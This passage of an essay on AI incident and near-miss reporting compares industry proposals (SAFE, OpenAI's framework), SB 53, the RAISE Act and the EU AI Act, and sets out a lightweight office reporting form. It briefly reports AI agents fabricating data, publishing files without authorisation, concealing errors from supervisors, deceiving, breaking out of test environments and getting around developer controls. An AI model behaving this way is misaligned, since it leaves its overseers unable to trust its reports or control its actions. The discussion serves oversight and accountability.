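The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report an attack even if its model apparently believed that the target was simulated. This rule is sensible because Anthropic later withdrew some of its claims about what its models had believed, and an outsider can establish what an agent accessed much more easily than what it intended.

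Members would preserve the prompts, the agent's traces (step-by-step records of its work), its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. An office that keeps the thirteen-field log would already have most of this. For credentials, noting which login the agent used will usually be enough.

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software surrounding an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, is its flight recorder. The comparison blurs a useful distinction between ASRS, which relies on people's written accounts, and flight recorders, which mainly serve accident investigators. A SAFE report would be backed by detailed records of the agent's actions, making it more useful to analysts but riskier for the company that files it.

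### Should reporters get immunity?

SAFE offers no legal protection in return for a report. TinyFish points out that, under the draft, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, so an opposing lawyer could demand the records a member had preserved for SAFE. The alliance is relying instead on cybersecurity's well-established habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But companies that share such information are usually describing attacks on themselves or their customers. It is much harder for them to admit what their own agents did to somebody else, as SAFE asks them to do.

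Accascina mainly objects to who would receive the reports. NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in aviation, whereas SAFE would consist of participating organisations, with governments admitted only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation has already said that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. That would stop one company from suppressing an embarrassing report, but the members might still share an interest in withholding some lessons. Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out risks, but it would not be alone in deciding whether publication is safe.

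There are also good reasons not to give AI companies immunity. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would agree to it after the summer's disclosures. Flores adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, while the public learned of the AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. Immunity gives a pilot who strays into controlled airspace a reason to report, since the aircraft may well have appeared on radar, but an AI company that alone knows about an incident can avoid a penalty by staying silent. Broad immunity could also leave victims without compensation and give companies less reason to prevent incidents.

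These arguments are strong against broad immunity but much weaker against protection as narrow as pilots have. An equivalent for AI would cover near misses that a company reported promptly and did not cause deliberately. Courts would still handle events that caused harm. Nobody would lose compensation, because a near miss has no victim. Companies would still be tempted to stay silent unless someone else could discover the event, so the protection would work best with outside inspection.

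GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends trying out such protections, known as safe harbours. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests a milder version, in which the EU's regulator would treat a company as acting in good faith if it reports all its incidents. Neither proposal would protect a company from bad publicity. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

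SAFE was still a request for comments in early September 2026, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. The alliance had more than 120 members by August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Without those three companies, SAFE would miss many of the most important incidents.

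OpenAI has since published its own reporting framework. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that the company released it with six incidents from the previous six months. In some of them, agents invented data, published files online without authorisation and concealed errors from the people supervising them. Such openness is useful, but LawAI points out that a company can later abandon it.

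### Compulsory and voluntary reports

Governments can require reports that companies won't volunteer. Wei and Heim examine nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries for lessons that could apply to AI. They compare choices such as whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous and whether reports go to a regulator. The table compares compulsory and voluntary systems, using the industries described so far.

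| | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Events that leave evidence, such as a roof fall in a mine | Events that only the people involved know about, such as a misheard instruction |
| Reason to report | A penalty for silence | Protection, or the hope of preventing a repeat |
| What a count can show | Trends, if the definition is clear and someone checks | A minimum number |
| Typical failure | A company decides that the event falls outside the rule | People don't bother, or report only what benefits them |

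A penalty for silence has little effect when nobody else can find out about the event, as is the case with most near misses involving AI tools. A law could hardly have made the analyst report the error in the revenue figure. Mandatory reporting works better when an agent breaks out of its test environment, because that event is easy to define and leaves records that an inspector can read. The carmakers who denied that their defects existed showed why clear definitions are essential. A sensible system would therefore require reports for a short list of events and provide a protected voluntary channel for the rest.

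### Which near misses the law covers

Existing AI laws come nowhere near this. The table shows three of the main ones.

| Law | Who must report | Near misses covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Certain deception by a model | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
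| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None | Generally 15 days after learning of the incident |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A law firm or software team that only uses such a model has no duty to report under the Act. The developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model. The fourth is the kind of deception described earlier, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If any critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

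New York's law differs mainly in its shorter deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the deadline period starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The exception for deception is very narrow in practice. July's break-in at Hugging Face was a serious harm event, but Jonathan Snow, an official in California's emergency services office, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena think each part of the deception test was open to argument in that case, and that the increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest part to show. They object that a developer often can't judge such matters before an investigation, which a report is supposed to help start.

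Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require providers to report near misses. It covers only "serious incidents", which are events that lead to one of the harms listed in the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55, which relies on the same definition. The European Commission interprets that definition more broadly for these models, to include serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI says it is unclear whether near misses count under Article 55, and wants the Commission to confirm that they do when they point to a materially higher risk.

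California's rules may change, because officials there have been asked by executive order to recommend a broader definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. Developers would also report any near miss that they themselves consider important to public safety, health or national security. The requirement to report specific events is stronger, because an outsider can check whether an event happened but can't easily challenge a company's opinion of its importance. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from failing to look for them.

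The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

SB 53 also bans retaliation against certain employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections don't help the analyst with the wrong revenue figure, so her own employer has to make reporting worth her time.

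### Reporting in one workplace

An office can adopt the main features of ASRS at little cost. The form can be short, because the log already holds the time, the model version and the instructions. A button beside each output could open the form and attach the transcript, leaving the user to supply only what the software can't know. The analyst's report might read:

> **What was wrong?** The tool gave me the 2023 revenue and labelled it 2024.
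>
> **How did you notice?** I remembered the figure from a call last week.
>
> **What would probably have happened otherwise?** We would have undervalued the company in Friday's report to the client.
>
> **Would you catch a similar error the same way next time?** No, I caught this one by luck.

Reporting an error this way takes about two minutes. If staff noticed 40 such errors a month, reporting them all would take 80 minutes. With a 20-minute form it would take more than 13 hours, and most people would probably stop reporting them. A report should also stop the software from deleting the transcript on its usual schedule. A ten-day reporting limit like the FAA's would help, because people would file reports while they still remember the details and before a 30-day deletion rule takes effect.

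The person who receives the reports should not manage the people who send them. Pilots report to NASA rather than to their regulator, the FAA, for the same reason. In a small firm, the recipient could be a colleague from another department. Names are useful at first because the recipient may have questions, but the recipient can remove them once those are answered. A very small team should not promise anonymity.

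Every reporter should get a reply that explains what will change or why nothing will. Suppose the analyst hears a few days later that the tool has confused financial years in four other reports, and that the team's template now asks for the date of each figure. She then knows that her two minutes were useful. If she hears nothing, she can reasonably conclude that nobody read her report. A monthly note with the names removed, like NASA's bulletin, would also warn colleagues who use the tool in the same way.

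The office should also promise not to use reports in appraisals, for or against anyone. Someone who reports ten errors may be a very careful reader, but a manager who saw only the total could think they were careless. Rewarding people for the number of reports they file would encourage trivial ones.

The promise needs limits that staff know in advance. Like the pilots' protection, it should exclude deliberate violations, such as knowingly signing a court filing that nobody has checked. It also binds the employer but not the courts, and a lawyer who discovers a false citation after filing may have a professional duty to correct it.

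The argument for these measures relies mainly on aviation, which is an imperfect comparison for office work. A pilot can lose a licence over a mistake and may be on board the next time the same thing happens. An analyst who catches her own error has less to fear, and also less to gain from reporting it. Convenience may therefore matter more in an office than protection from punishment. A manager can test this by introducing the short form first and seeing how the number of reports changes.

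### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on the error rate, the catch rate, and the share of caught errors that people report. If the new form works, people will report a larger share, and a manager who sees the number of reports rise may think the tool has got worse. The table shows how the three rates combine over a month.

| What happened | Errors | Catch rate | Share of caught errors reported | Reports |
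|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 80% | 25% | 4 |
| People report more | 20 | 80% | 75% | 12 |
| People report more and the tool improves | 10 | 80% | 75% | 6 |
| The tool gets worse | 60 | 80% | 25% | 12 |

In the second row, reports have tripled although the tool is no worse, so the office has three times as many examples to learn from. In the third, reports have risen by half although the tool makes half as many errors. The fourth row has the same number of reports as the second, but there the rise is bad news.

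To tell these cases apart, the office can estimate what share of caught errors people report. Someone takes a random sample of drafts that users changed, picks out the corrections serious enough to count as near misses, and checks how many were reported. If 5 of 20 were, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. The true share is probably lower, because the sample can't include errors that people corrected outside the software, as the analyst did.

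Harm events and errors found later provide another check. If reports triple while both stay level, people are probably reporting more of what they catch. If all three rise, the tool or the work has probably changed, and the office should repeat its audit of the error rate. A manager should never set a target for reducing reports, because staff can meet it most easily by not reporting.
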